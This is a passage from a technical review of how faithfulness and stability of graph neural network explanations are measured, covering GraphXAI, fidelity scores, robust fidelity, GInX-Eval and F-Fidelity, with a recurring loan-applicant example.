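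GraphSAGE, the type of GNN in this study, makes interchangeable links more likely because it usually averages the messages from a node's neighbours, and a random sample gives a good estimate of an average. If the 40 neighbours have six late payments on average, with a standard deviation of three, the average of ten random neighbours will typically be within about 0.8 of six. Under the update rule in the three-customer example, only half of that difference reaches the applicant in a round. The bank's graph also links people with similar applications, which makes the neighbours more alike. Averaging seems a likely cause of the random baseline's strength, though Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju don't test this.

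A tie therefore means the score gives no reason to trust the marked links over any others. The tie can't show whether the explainer failed or there was no single correct explanation. The score also tests only whether the marked links are enough to keep the prediction, so a mask could score well while missing links whose removal would change the prediction.

Scores much worse than chance are more informative. On Citeseer, GraphMASK (0.170) and PGExplainer (0.129) did much worse than random links (0.005). Gaps this large suggest that both explainers consistently kept links that misrepresented the paper to the GNN. The 25% cut-off may have made this worse. Papers in Citeseer have about three links each on average, so the mask can keep at most one, and a single unusual neighbour can then represent all of them.

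In the more recent molecular benchmark by Proszewska and colleagues (2025), every atom-level explainer beat chance at finding the relevant atoms. However, these scores measure agreement with a known pattern rather than faithfulness to the model. An explainer that can find a boron atom may also do no better than chance when choosing among a bank customer's 40 similar neighbours.

### Faithfulness on graphs with planted shapes

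Explainers have a better chance to stand out in GraphXAI, because shapes in its ShapeGGen graphs determine the labels. The table shows unfaithfulness on SG-Base, the standard graph, for two types of GNN: GIN, which the 2025 molecular benchmark also used, and GCN (graph convolutional network), which is older and simpler. The link and feature scores are for GIN, and a dash means the explainer doesn't produce that kind of mask.

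| Explainer | Nodes (GIN) | Nodes (GCN) | Links | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.579 | 0.638 | 0.419 | 0.016 |
| Plain gradients | 0.392 | 0.498 | – | 0.015 |
| GradCAM | 0.452 | 0.620 | – | – |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.557 | 0.653 | – | 0.016 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.545 | 0.672 | – | 0.016 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.632 | 0.302 | 0.017 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.541 | 0.622 | – | – |
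| PGExplainer | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.171 | – |
| SubgraphX | 0.254 | 0.344 | 0.548 | – |

SubgraphX gives clearly the most faithful node explanations. Agarwal and colleagues report that its explanations were 64.80% less unfaithful than those of the other methods across all the ShapeGGen graphs. With GIN, five of the other seven explainers were only slightly better than randomly chosen nodes. With GCN, only SubgraphX and plain gradients were clearly better than random, and two methods were worse.

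For links, PGExplainer did best and SubgraphX did worse than random. Each of these two methods did best with the kind of explanation it was designed to produce, since SubgraphX searches for groups of nodes and PGExplainer scores links. GNNExplainer, which also learns link scores, beat random by more on links (0.302 against 0.419 for random) than on nodes. Some of the apparent unfaithfulness may therefore come from converting one kind of mask into another.

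GNNExplainer outperformed random links in this study but repeatedly tied with them in the earlier one. One possible reason is that GIN adds up the neighbours' messages instead of averaging them. Removing links therefore changes the total even when the neighbours are alike, so choosing the links carefully may matter more. But the two studies also use different data and formulas, and neither isolates the effect of the architecture.

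For features, plain gradients scored 0.015, much better than the scores in the other columns, but random features scored 0.016, and each score has a standard error of 0.001. Agarwal and colleagues call all the feature explanations highly faithful in the caption to these results, but describe the best of them as relatively weak in the main text. The second description is fairer, because the GNN's predictions barely change when random features are removed, so an explainer can hardly score better than random.

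SubgraphX also lost its lead on real molecules. On benzene its unfaithfulness was 0.513, the same as for random atoms, even though it marked the benzene ring more accurately than any other method. On MUTAG and fluoride-carbonyl it was slightly worse than random. Integrated Gradients had the lowest unfaithfulness on all three datasets, with 0.182 on benzene. A chemist who chose an explainer by its SG-Base results would therefore not have chosen the most faithful one for any of these datasets.

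Agarwal and colleagues also varied the graphs to see when explainers fail. They compared SG-Base, which contains five-node houses, with a graph that contains triangles. The eight explainers had a mean unfaithfulness of 0.7476 with houses and 59.98% less, or about 0.30, with triangles. If the GNN had been certain of its predictions, these scores would mean that the original class kept about 25% of its probability with houses and 70% with triangles.

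The figure of 0.7476 is hard to reconcile with the table above, where the eight node scores for SG-Base, the graph with houses, average 0.48 with GIN and 0.58 with GCN. Agarwal and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The two graphs also differ in class balance as well as shape size. The one with triangles has almost equal numbers of nodes in its two classes, while SG-Base has twice as many in one class as in the other. The 25% cut-off may also leave out more of a large shape than of a small one. The comparison doesn't include random masks, so it can't show whether only explainers get worse on larger shapes or whether any mask would.

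The test of homophily was better controlled. The two graphs had the same numbers of nodes and links and the same settings, except for whether linked nodes had similar or dissimilar features. Explanations were 55.98% more faithful when linked nodes were similar. Perhaps a node that the mask keeps can then stand in for a removed neighbour, as with the bank's customers. If so, random masks would benefit too, but this comparison also lacks a random baseline.

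### Link scores miss combined effects

Some unfaithfulness may be unavoidable for any explainer that scores each link separately. In the three-customer example, cutting Anna's link with Ben lowers her final value by 5.5, and cutting Ben's link with Clara lowers it by 1. Cutting both links lowers it by 5.5, rather than the sum of 6.5, because Clara can only affect Anna through Ben, so cutting Anna's link with Ben already removes Clara's effect.

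Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this for GNNs built from graph convolutions and ReLU, a common non-linear function that sets negative numbers to zero. If the links stay fixed, such a GNN is locally linear in the node features, so a list of feature scores can describe it exactly within a small enough region. With more than one convolution layer, the GNN is not locally linear in the links, so even the best list of link scores only approximates it.

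They measure faithfulness differently to reflect this. They treat an explanation as a simple function p that should respond to changes in the graph in the same way as the GNN, F:

unfaithfulness = average of [(p(X, A) − p(X − ε_X, A − ε_A)) − (F(X, A) − F(X − ε_X, A − ε_A))]².

X is the table of node features, A is the table of links, and each ε is a small random change. If a change lowers the GNN's output by 0.30 and the explanation predicts a drop of 0.10, the error is 0.20 and its square is 0.04. The explanation only has to predict how the GNN's output changes, not the output itself.

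Their own explainer, KEC, chooses p to minimise this error. For a GNN with two layers, p has one term for the features of nodes one step away and another for the features of nodes two steps away. The second term uses the table of links multiplied by itself, which counts the two-step paths between nodes, so p can represent that Clara reaches Anna only through Ben. A least-squares formula then gives the best weights for the terms. Wang and colleagues report that KEC was up to three orders of magnitude more faithful than earlier methods in tests on BA-Shapes, Cora and Citeseer.

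KEC had a considerable advantage in this comparison because it minimises the error that the comparison measures. The result also applies only to the function p, while KEC's users get its gradient, which is again one number per link or feature. Those numbers alone don't show that cutting both of the example's links has less effect than the separate cuts suggest.

### What an upper bound can prove

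Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju also approached faithfulness mathematically. Their Theorem 1 puts a ceiling on their unfaithfulness score:

unfaithfulness ≤ γ × (1 + |K|)/|K| × ‖Δ‖₂.

Δ is the change the mask makes to the information the GNN receives, and ‖Δ‖₂ is its size. γ limits how much the GNN can amplify that change. The proof relies on Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 2, inputs 0.1 apart give outputs at most 0.2 apart.

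The proof uses a small GNN with one message-passing layer and a classifier. Suppose a mask removes two of the applicant's features, with values 0.3 and 0.4. The size of the change is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and it passes through the network in four steps:

1. The message-passing layer multiplies the applicant's features by a table of weights. If these weights can stretch a distance by at most 1.5, the change is now at most 0.75.
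2. A smooth non-linear function called softplus follows. Its slope never exceeds 1, so the limit stays at 0.75.
3. The classifier applies more weights. If they can stretch a distance by at most 2, the limit rises to 1.5.
4. The softmax function turns the results into probabilities. With two classes, it at least halves any distance, which brings the limit back to 0.75.

γ is the product of the four factors, 1.5 × 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, and multiplying it by the original change of 0.5 gives 0.75 again. The fraction (1 + |K|)/|K| comes from averaging over the copies. With 50 members in K it is 1.02, so the final bound is about 0.77.

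The argument for a link mask is the same, except that Δ comes from the neighbours whose links the mask removes, and γ uses the weights that the GNN applies to neighbours.

The proof has a flaw in the step from one applicant to all the copies, where it assumes that the random noise in the removed features cancels out. The noise cancels when the features themselves are added up, but not when their sizes are, because sizes are never negative. Suppose the mask removes a single feature whose value is 0 for the applicant, and the noise turns it into 1 in one copy and −1 in another. Δ is then zero, so the theorem gives a bound of zero, yet removing the feature can still change the GNN's predictions for both copies. The bound is approximately right only if the changes to the features are tiny. In the experiments, each feature had a 10% chance of changing, and the noise came from a standard normal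 distribution, so a typical change was somewhat less than one unit. Averaging the size of the removed features over the copies would avoid the problem.

The extension to deeper networks is also incomplete. For feature masks, it multiplies the weights that each layer applies to a node's own features, so it leaves out information that travels to a neighbour and back. In the three-customer example, Anna's weight for her own value is 1 in both rounds, so the product is 1. But one more late payment raises her final value by 1.125, because an extra 0.125 returns through Ben.

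Neither problem appeared in the one test of the theorem. On the German credit graph, no method's measured unfaithfulness exceeded its bound, though GNNExplainer's came very close. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju also ranked the seven explainers and two random baselines by bound and by measured unfaithfulness. The rank correlation was 0.72 (p = 0.03), where 1 would mean identical rankings, and the researchers take this as strong agreement between theory and measurement.

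With only nine methods, that correlation could arise just because the bound separates two groups of methods. Four methods that select features (random features, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and GraphLIME) scored between 0.158 and 0.208, and the other five scored between 0.034 and 0.131. A bound that separated these groups but ordered the methods within each at random would have an average rank correlation of 0.75 with the measured scores. The reported correlation is therefore no evidence that the bound correctly ranks the methods that select features by faithfulness.

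There is also a reason to expect that it can't. For a given GNN, γ is the same for every feature mask, so the bound depends only on the size of the features that the mask removes. If the applicant's savings and the length of her loan have the same numerical value, removing either one gives the same bound, even if the GNN uses only her savings.

An upper bound on a violation doesn't prove that a violation exists. A bound of 0.77 is compatible with any unfaithfulness from 0, a perfect score, to 0.77. An explainer with a bound of 0.8 may therefore still be more faithful than one with a bound of 0.3. A bound also doesn't guarantee that the violation is small, because the bound itself may be large. If both sets of weights in the worked example were twice as strong, γ would be 6 and the bound would be about 3.1, more than twice the highest possible score. Extra layers make such large bounds more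 likely because their factors multiply.

A bound is useful when it is small, but it may be small because of the GNN rather than the explanation method. If the GNN hardly responds to its input, γ is small and every mask, even a random one, gets a low bound. The study's other seven theorems also give upper bounds, on instability and on the two fairness mismatches, and have the same limitations.

Proving that an explanation is unfaithful requires a lower bound on its unfaithfulness, and Wang and colleagues derive one for explanations that consist of a subgraph. It compares the GNN's average responses to small changes on the full graph and on the subgraph. Suppose such changes lower the output by an average of 0.05 on the full graph and 0.10 on the subgraph. The difference is 0.05, so unfaithfulness by their measure is at least 0.05² = 0.0025. This bound can also miss unfaithful explanations,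 because if the subgraph responds too strongly to some changes and too weakly to others, the errors can cancel in the average and make the bound zero.

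## Can the faithfulness scores themselves be trusted?

An explanation of the loan applicant's refusal can fail in two ways. The ten links it marks may not be enough to produce the refusal, or they may be enough but make no difference because her other thirty links would have produced it anyway. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) requires a faithful explanation to be both sufficient and necessary. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction holds when the complement (everything the explanation leaves out) changes, and necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation changes and the complement stays the same. The unfaithfulness scores of Agarwal and colleagues measure only sufficiency.

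### Fid− and Fid+

Researchers usually estimate the two halves with a pair of fidelity scores:

Fid− = average of [P(y | whole graph) − P(y | explanation alone)]

Fid+ = average of [P(y | whole graph) − P(y | graph without the explanation)]

P(y | …) is the GNN's predicted probability of class y. A low Fid− suggests that the explanation is sufficient, and a high Fid+ suggests that it is necessary. The GNN gave the applicant a 90% probability of being a bad risk with all her links and 60% with only the ten marked ones, so her Fid− is 0.30. If it gives 85% with only the other thirty, her Fid+ is 0.05, and the marked links were hardly necessary.

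*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) takes the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. For the applicant, this is 2 × 0.05 × 0.70 / (0.05 + 0.70) ≈ 0.09. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so good sufficiency can't make up for poor necessity.

Small differences in the formulas can change how an explanation scores. Some versions count only whether the predicted class changes. The applicant remains a "bad risk" in both tests, so her explanation would get a perfect Fid− of 0 but a useless Fid+ of 0. Other versions use the true class as y instead of the predicted one, which can make the score misleading when the GNN is wrong. The German credit model was wrong often enough for this to matter. Suppose the applicant would have repaid, and deleting her marked links raises the probability of "good risk" from 10% to 80%. The links were necessary for the mistaken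 refusal, but Fid+ for the true class is 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70, whereas it would be +0.70 for the predicted class.

Papers also use the names of these metrics inconsistently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes Fidelity+ as adding the highest-scoring elements to an empty input and Fidelity− as removing edges, which is roughly the reverse of the definitions above. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, give "sufficiency" as another name for fidelity+, although most papers use fidelity+ to estimate necessity.

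### The out-of-distribution objection

Both scores require the GNN to make predictions from pieces of graphs. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, argue that these predictions often mean little, and use MUTAG as an example. If the explanation for a mutagenic molecule is its nitro group, calculating Fid− means deleting everything else and giving the GNN a fragment with two bonds. Suppose the probability of "mutagenic" then falls from 95% to 30%. The GNN may have relied on other parts of the molecule. But it trained only on whole molecules, so it may also be responding erratically to a graph unlike any it has seen, known as an out-of-distribution input. Fid+ has the same problem, because it gives the GNN a molecule with a piece missing.

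The GNN's response to a bare fragment is part of its behaviour, but a chemist wants to know why the GNN classified a whole molecule as mutagenic. Zheng and colleagues therefore define a good explanation using only graphs that could really occur. Among the graphs that contain the marked subgraph, the rest of the graph should give almost no information about the GNN's output. If the GNN classifies nearly every molecule with a nitro group as mutagenic, the nitro group is a good explanation, whatever the GNN predicts for the group alone. Nobody can calculate exactly how much information the rest of the graph gives, because that requires the probabilities of all possible graphs, so researchers use fidelity scores instead.

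Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, looked for the problem in MUTAG. They projected a trained GIN's representation of each molecule onto a plane. Explanations of toxic molecules lay closer to the non-toxic molecules than to the toxic ones, and the GIN classified these fragments as non-toxic. Such projections can distort distances, so the plot is only suggestive.

Amara and colleagues provide better evidence with a control experiment. They used artificial graphs that contain either a house or a grid, and built an "inverse" explainer that ranks the shape's edges below all others. Deleting the top-ranked edges first leaves the shape intact, so the GNN should still classify the graphs correctly, but its accuracy fell. When they trained the GNN further on the reduced graphs, its accuracy no longer fell, so those graphs still contained the information it needed.

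The faithfulness rankings were correspondingly odd. On graphs made from images of handwritten digits, the inverse explainer scored best by far. On another artificial dataset, random edges came first. The ground-truth explanations scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on all but one dataset. Amara and colleagues point out that one can't tell from these scores whether the fragments distorted the GNN's predictions or the GNN relied on something other than the ground truth.

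### Deleting only a few edges

Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, robust fidelity, which keeps the altered graphs close to the originals. To estimate necessity, it deletes each marked edge with 10% probability instead of deleting them all. To estimate sufficiency, it keeps every marked edge and deletes each unmarked one with 10% probability. Both estimates average the change in the prediction over many trials (50 in their experiments). For the applicant, a typical trial deletes one of her ten marked links when estimating necessity, or three of the thirty unmarked ones when estimating sufficiency.

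To test the score, they removed 0% to 90% of the correct edges from ground-truth explanations, added 0% to 90% of the other edges, and counted how many edges each damaged explanation had wrong. A good score should get steadily worse as this count rises. The table gives the rank correlation between the count and each score, which should be −1 for Fid+ and 1 for Fid−.

| GNN and dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
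|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
| GIN, BA-2motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

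The ordinary scores often had little relation to how damaged the explanations were, while the robust scores tracked the damage almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, both versions ranked the explanations backwards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on that dataset. If so, the GIN may never have learned the planted grid, and the ground truth may be at fault rather than the scores.

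The near-perfect correlations show that robust fidelity detects missing edges, but they don't show whether it detects unnecessary ones. Zheng and colleagues calculated each correlation with the share of added edges held fixed, because fidelity scores ignore an explanation's size and give the whole graph a trivially optimal score.

The scale also depends on the size of the explanation. With a deletion probability of 10%, a two-bond nitro group stays intact in 0.9² = 81% of trials. Even if losing either bond took the probability of "mutagenic" from 100% to 0%, robust Fid+ would be only 0.19. For an explanation with ten edges, where losing any one had the same effect, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, so a low value may only mean that the explanation is small.

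### Training the GNN on damaged graphs

GInX-Eval, the procedure of Amara and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and makes the GNN familiar with the damaged graphs:

1. An explainer ranks the edges of every graph in the training and test sets.
2. The researchers delete the top 10% of edges from all these graphs, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%.
3. At each level they train the GNN further on the reduced training graphs, a step called fine-tuning.
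4. They measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. The GInX score is one minus this accuracy, so a high score means that the deleted edges carried information the GNN couldn't replace.

On this test, GradCAM, Integrated Gradients, PGExplainer and two other methods did no better than random edges, while GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer did well. The results were nearly the opposite in the 2025 molecular benchmark, where gradient methods were best at locating known atoms and GNNExplainer was worst. However, the two tests measure different things, and there is no strong reason to treat either as the right one.

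GInX-Eval also does not reliably separate good explanations from random ones. On every dataset except benzene, deleting random edges lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the ground-truth edges. Amara and colleagues suggest that informative edges depend on one another, so removing a few of them at random causes most of the loss in accuracy. A score that matches both baselines, as GNNExplainer's did, is therefore only weak evidence that an explainer finds the right edges.

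A more basic problem is that fine-tuning changes the model. If the bank's GNN rejects people for late payments and a researcher deletes late payments from the data, the fine-tuned GNN may learn to use savings instead and stay just as accurate. Late payments would then look unimportant, although the original GNN relied on them. GInX-Eval therefore measures which edges a GNN can learn to do without, while the applicant needs to know which edges the bank's original GNN used.

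Fine-tuning on graphs that an explainer has altered can also leak the class to the GNN. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, raise this objection to ROAR, the image-classification method on which GInX-Eval builds. Suppose an explainer always marks bonds in a corner of the molecule when the GNN predicts "toxic" and bonds in the middle when it predicts "non-toxic". Once the marked bonds are deleted, a GNN could learn to tell the classes apart by where bonds are missing. Accuracy would stay high even if the deleted bonds were the important ones.

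F-Fidelity combines the two remedies. It fine-tunes the model once on inputs with random parts removed, so no explainer influences the training. It then deletes random subsets of the marked or unmarked parts, as robust fidelity does, but never a larger share than was removed in fine-tuning. If that share is 10%, the test deletes at most four of the applicant's 40 links.

The F-Fidelity experiments used images, time series and text. The researchers added increasing noise to explanations from standard methods, which gave them a known order from best to worst. For GradCAM explanations on one set of images, the necessity score should have had a correlation of −1 with this order. The actual correlation was 0.81 for ordinary fidelity, 0.99 for ROAR, 0.20 for robust fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity, so ordinary fidelity and ROAR tended to rate noisier explanations as better. In many of the other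 comparisons, robust fidelity was already perfect or nearly so, which left F-Fidelity little room to improve on it. It is unclear how much F-Fidelity would help on graphs, and it still tests a fine-tuned copy of the GNN instead of the one that made the decision.

These corrections have not become standard. Proszewska and Siddharth list 19 earlier papers on GNN explanations, 16 of which test sufficiency, necessity or both. By their count, 14 of those 16, including two from 2025, do not account for the out-of-distribution problem. Their framework samples random subgraphs that contain the explanation and checks whether the GNN predicts the same class.

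### A common template

Azzolin and colleagues show that the scores are all instances of one calculation. Someone chooses a set of allowed changes to the graph and how likely each one is. They also choose a divergence, which is a measure of how far the GNN's output moves. The score is the average movement:

Suf = average of d(output for G, output for G′), where G′ keeps the explanation and changes the complement

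Nec = average of d(output for G, output for G′), where G′ keeps the complement and changes the explanation

Here d is the divergence, G is the original graph and G′ is the changed graph. The table shows the choices behind the common scores, including the probability of sufficiency and the probability of necessity. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines the probability of sufficiency as the percentage of graphs for which the explanation alone keeps the prediction the same, and the probability of necessity as the percentage for which removing the explanation changes the prediction.

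| Score | Estimates | Measure of movement | Allowed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness (GraphXAI) | Sufficiency | KL divergence | Set unmarked features to zero |
| Fid− | Sufficiency | Change in the predicted class's probability | Remove everything unmarked |
| Robust Fid− | Sufficiency | Same as Fid− | Delete random unmarked edges |
| Probability of sufficiency | Sufficiency | Whether the class stays the same | Multiply unmarked parts by their scores |
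| Fid+ | Necessity | Same as Fid− | Remove everything marked |
| Robust Fid+ | Necessity | Same as Fid− | Delete random marked edges |
| Probability of necessity | Necessity | Whether the class changes | Multiply marked parts by their scores |

Azzolin and colleagues convert the averages to exp(−Suf) and 1 − exp(−Nec) so that higher values are better, and define faithfulness as the harmonic mean of the two. The applicant's changes of 0.30 and 0.05 become 0.74 and 0.05, with a harmonic mean of 0.09. GraphXAI's unfaithfulness score is one minus the converted sufficiency, computed using the KL divergence.

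### Scores that can't stand in for one another

Scores that share a template aren't interchangeable. Azzolin and colleagues prove that an explanation with a perfect score under one set of allowed changes can have the worst possible score under another. Suppose that deleting the applicant's unmarked links never affects the GNN's output, so her explanation is perfectly sufficient under that test. Another test keeps her ten marked links but replaces the rest with those of a customer with an excellent record. If the GNN then predicts the opposite with near certainty, the same explanation gets almost the worst score. The proof applies this idea to any explanation contained in a graph that gets a very different prediction, because a test can consist of that graph alone.

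Changing only the divergence does less harm. Proper divergences are zero only when the outputs are identical, so any two of them agree on whether an explanation is perfectly sufficient. But many scores aren't proper divergences, because they depend only on the predicted class. If the probabilities of three classes change from (0.6, 0.4, 0) to (0.6, 0, 0.4), the predicted class and its probability stay the same, but the KL divergence is infinite.

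The proof shows only that large disagreements are possible, so they may still be rare. To see what happens in practice, Azzolin and colleagues compared the sufficiency of explanations from LECI, GSAT and CIGA, three GNNs that select a subgraph before predicting. They used Motif2, a dataset of artificial graphs in which a house, a five-node cycle or a shape called a crane is attached to a larger base. One test swapped the complement for that of another graph and also deleted edges, while the other only deleted edges. They ran both tests on graphs like the training data and on graphs with a new kind of base. The table gives scores out of 100, with the variation over five training runs and the rank in brackets.

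| Graphs | GNN | Swap and delete | Only delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | LECI | 81 ± 3 (1st) | 82 ± 3 (2nd) |
| | GSAT | 78 ± 1 (2nd) | 84 ± 2 (1st) |
| | CIGA | 65 ± 7 (3rd) | 73 ± 6 (3rd) |
| With a new base | LECI | 83 ± 6 (2nd) | 88 ± 6 (1st) |
| | GSAT | 76 ± 2 (3rd) | 79 ± 3 (3rd) |
| | CIGA | 85 ± 9 (1st) | 86 ± 3 (2nd) |

The top two methods swap places in both halves of the table when the type of change differs. But their scores are only two or three points apart, about as much as they vary between training runs, so these reversals could be chance. CIGA's move from last place to first is larger (65 to 85), though it comes from explaining different graphs as well as using different replacements. On a second dataset, the type of change never affected the ranking, and on a third, the ranking was the same in every test. The scores themselves were less stable than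 the rankings. On the third dataset, CIGA scored 30 in one test and 43 in the other.

Proszewska and Siddharth warn that scores based on the size of the output are unreliable for comparing different GNNs, because models differ in their output scales and decision boundaries. If a GNN rarely gives a probability above 60%, that probability can't fall as far as one that is usually 99%, so the GNN's explanations may look more sufficient even if they are no better.

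### Why a bloated explanation can score well

The usual necessity scores have a flaw that remains whichever divergence is used. Suppose a one-layer GNN makes a prediction about Anna, who is at the end of a line of customers: she is linked to Ben, Ben to Clara, Clara to the next customer, and so on. The GNN has only one layer, so Ben is the only other customer who can affect her prediction. With the numbers from the earlier example, Anna's value is 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, and it falls to 2 without her link to Ben. The perfect explanation is that single link. A bloated one might also include nine links further down the line, none of which can affect the result.

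| Explanation | Fid+ (delete all) | Robust Fid+ (delete each with 30% probability) | Delete exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna–Ben | 2 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Anna–Ben and one irrelevant link | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Anna–Ben and nine irrelevant links | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The numbers are the average drop in Anna's value. Fid+ deletes the whole explanation, which always includes Anna's link to Ben, so the result is the same for all three explanations. Robust Fid+ deletes that link in 30% of trials, however many other links the explanation contains. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, in general, Fid+, robust Fid+ and the probability of necessity are unaffected by the number of truly irrelevant edges in an explanation.

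Deleting a fixed number of edges solves the problem, because irrelevant edges then use up some of the deletions. This advantage disappears if the number grows with the explanation. The number shouldn't grow with the graph either. Suppose an explanation has two edges, only one of which matters, and the test deletes a number of its edges equal to 10% of the edges in the graph. In a graph of ten edges, the test deletes one edge, which is the important one half the time. In a graph of 20, it always removes the important edge because it deletes both, although the explanation is the same. Azzolin and colleagues therefore set the number to a percentage of the average graph size in the dataset.

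They compared this corrected score with robust Fid+ on GSAT's explanations for Motif2, keeping either the top 30% or the top 90% of edges. An explanation that keeps 90% of a graph says almost nothing about which part mattered. Higher is better:

| Score | Top 30% of edges | Top 90% of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Fid+ | 18 ± 2 | 21 ± 2 |
| Corrected necessity | 54 ± 4 | 34 ± 2 |

Robust Fid+ slightly favoured the bloated explanation, while the corrected score clearly penalised it. However, the correction depends on the number of deletions, which Azzolin and colleagues give as 30% of the average graph for this comparison. On an average graph, that deletes all of the smaller explanation and a third of the bloated one. On a much smaller graph, it may delete both explanations entirely, which brings back the flaw of Fid+.

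F-Fidelity partly avoids the flaw too. Once its limit on deletions takes effect, a larger explanation doesn't lead to more deletions, so including irrelevant parts lowers the score. The researchers prove that, under idealised conditions, the score rises until the explanation contains all the most influential parts and eventually falls if the explanation keeps growing. This result could replace an arbitrary 25% cut-off, but the proof assumes that the explainer already ranks the parts correctly. The limit is also a share of each input, which creates the dependence on graph size that Azzolin and colleagues warn about.

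### Is a perfectly faithful explanation worth having?

Azzolin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly faithful explanation can be useless. If a GNN is injective, meaning it never gives the same output for two different inputs, the only perfectly faithful explanation of a node's prediction is the node's entire L-hop neighbourhood, where L is the number of layers. For a prediction about a whole graph, the only such explanation is the whole graph.

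If an explanation leaves out one link in the neighbourhood, deleting that link must change an injective GNN's output, even if only slightly, so the explanation is not perfectly sufficient. An explanation that includes the whole neighbourhood is both sufficient and necessary, because nothing outside it can affect the output and any change inside it does. But anyone who knows the number of layers can find this neighbourhood without looking at what the GNN has learned. For the bank's applicant, the explanation would consist of hundreds of customers and would not show why the GNN refused her.

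The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The task has two classes.
- The allowed changes can delete or alter parts of the graph but not add any. If additions are possible, there may be no perfectly faithful explanation at all, because someone could always add the pattern typical of the other class.
- For predictions about nodes, messages travel only along the graph's edges.
- The score registers any movement in the probabilities. If only a change of class counts, the argument fails, since a fall from 90% to 89.9% leaves the applicant a bad risk.

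Injectivity is the most demanding assumption, because the proof needs it for the whole path from graph to probability. The bank's GraphSAGE model doesn't meet it because it averages over neighbours, so it can't distinguish two neighbours with 2 and 10 late payments from two with 6 each. Summing, as GIN does, helps to distinguish different neighbourhoods, but a GIN that has learned to ignore a feature completely isn't injective either. The theorem also wouldn't apply to a molecular GNN that gave exactly the same probability to every molecule without boron. Assuming injectivity amounts to assuming that the GNN uses every detail of its input, which is why the theorem concludes that a perfect explanation must include every detail. Azzolin and colleagues cite work that questions whether GNNs can learn to be truly injective.

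In practice, the theorem rules out very little, because an explanation doesn't need to account for the last millionth of a probability. Azzolin and colleagues accept that a smaller explanation can be faithful enough. The theorem does show why the best possible sufficiency score is a poor target. For many GNNs, adding more of the neighbourhood is a sure way to improve the score, but it makes the explanation less useful. A sufficiency score of 0.95 means something different for an explanation with ten links than for one with 300.

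### What a reported score must disclose

Suppose the bank tells a regulator that its explanations are "99% faithful". It may have deleted a random tenth of each applicant's unmarked links and found that the probability of "bad risk" moved by one percentage point. Deleting all the unmarked links might have moved it by 30 points. The same explanation can produce both results, and the bank has an obvious reason to publish the first. Azzolin and colleagues therefore argue that organisations that certify explanations should have to disclose the settings behind a score.

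To interpret a score, a reader needs to know:

- whether it estimates sufficiency, necessity or a combination, since the names alone don't settle this;
- how it measures movement, and whether it follows the predicted class, the true class or all classes;
- what it changes, how much, and how often. Removing an edge outright and setting its weight to zero are different tests, and Amara and colleagues found that the three best explainers differed between them on every dataset but one;
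- how large the explanations are, and who chose the cut-off;
- whether the score comes from the original GNN or a fine-tuned copy;
- what a random explanation of the same size scores under the same settings.

Incomplete reporting can make faithfulness scores hard to interpret. The main text of the 2025 paper by Azzolin and colleagues sets the number of deletions in the necessity comparison at 30% of the average graph, but its appendix says 5% in all experiments. The paper's overall faithfulness figures are the best of three explanation sizes (30%, 60% and 90% of the edges), so they may not describe short explanations. The necessity scores may also have a maximum below 100. If the divergence is the sum of the absolute changes in probability, it can't exceed 2, so the converted necessity can't exceed 1 − exp(−2), or about 86 out of 100. The score of 54 in the table above would then be closer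 to the maximum than a 100-point scale suggests.

Full disclosure doesn't settle which test to use. Azzolin and colleagues recommend stricter tests when the stakes are high, and their strictest allows any change to the graph outside the explanation, including new nodes and edges. But an explanation of a loan refusal could fail that test merely because adding a hundred creditworthy neighbours would have got the applicant the loan. For loan decisions, it would be more sensible to allow only changes that could happen to a real customer, and to publish a list of those changes.

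## Do explanations stay the same when the graph barely changes?

A clerk corrects the amount on a loan application by a few euros, and the bank's GNN still classifies the applicant as a bad risk. To test whether the explanation is stable, a researcher runs the explainer again and compares the new mask with the old one.

### Two distances between masks

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju define

instability = D(E_u, E_u′).

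E_u is the mask for the applicant, and E_u′ is the mask for a slightly altered copy of her that gets the same prediction. D is the normalised L1 distance between the two masks. If the masks contain only zeros and ones, D is the share of entries that differ.

In GraphXAI, Agarwal and colleagues use

instability = max [1 − cos(M, M′)].

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the original mask M and the mask M′ for an altered graph. The maximum is over altered graphs for which the GNN predicts the same class and its output or internal numbers change only by a tiny amount.

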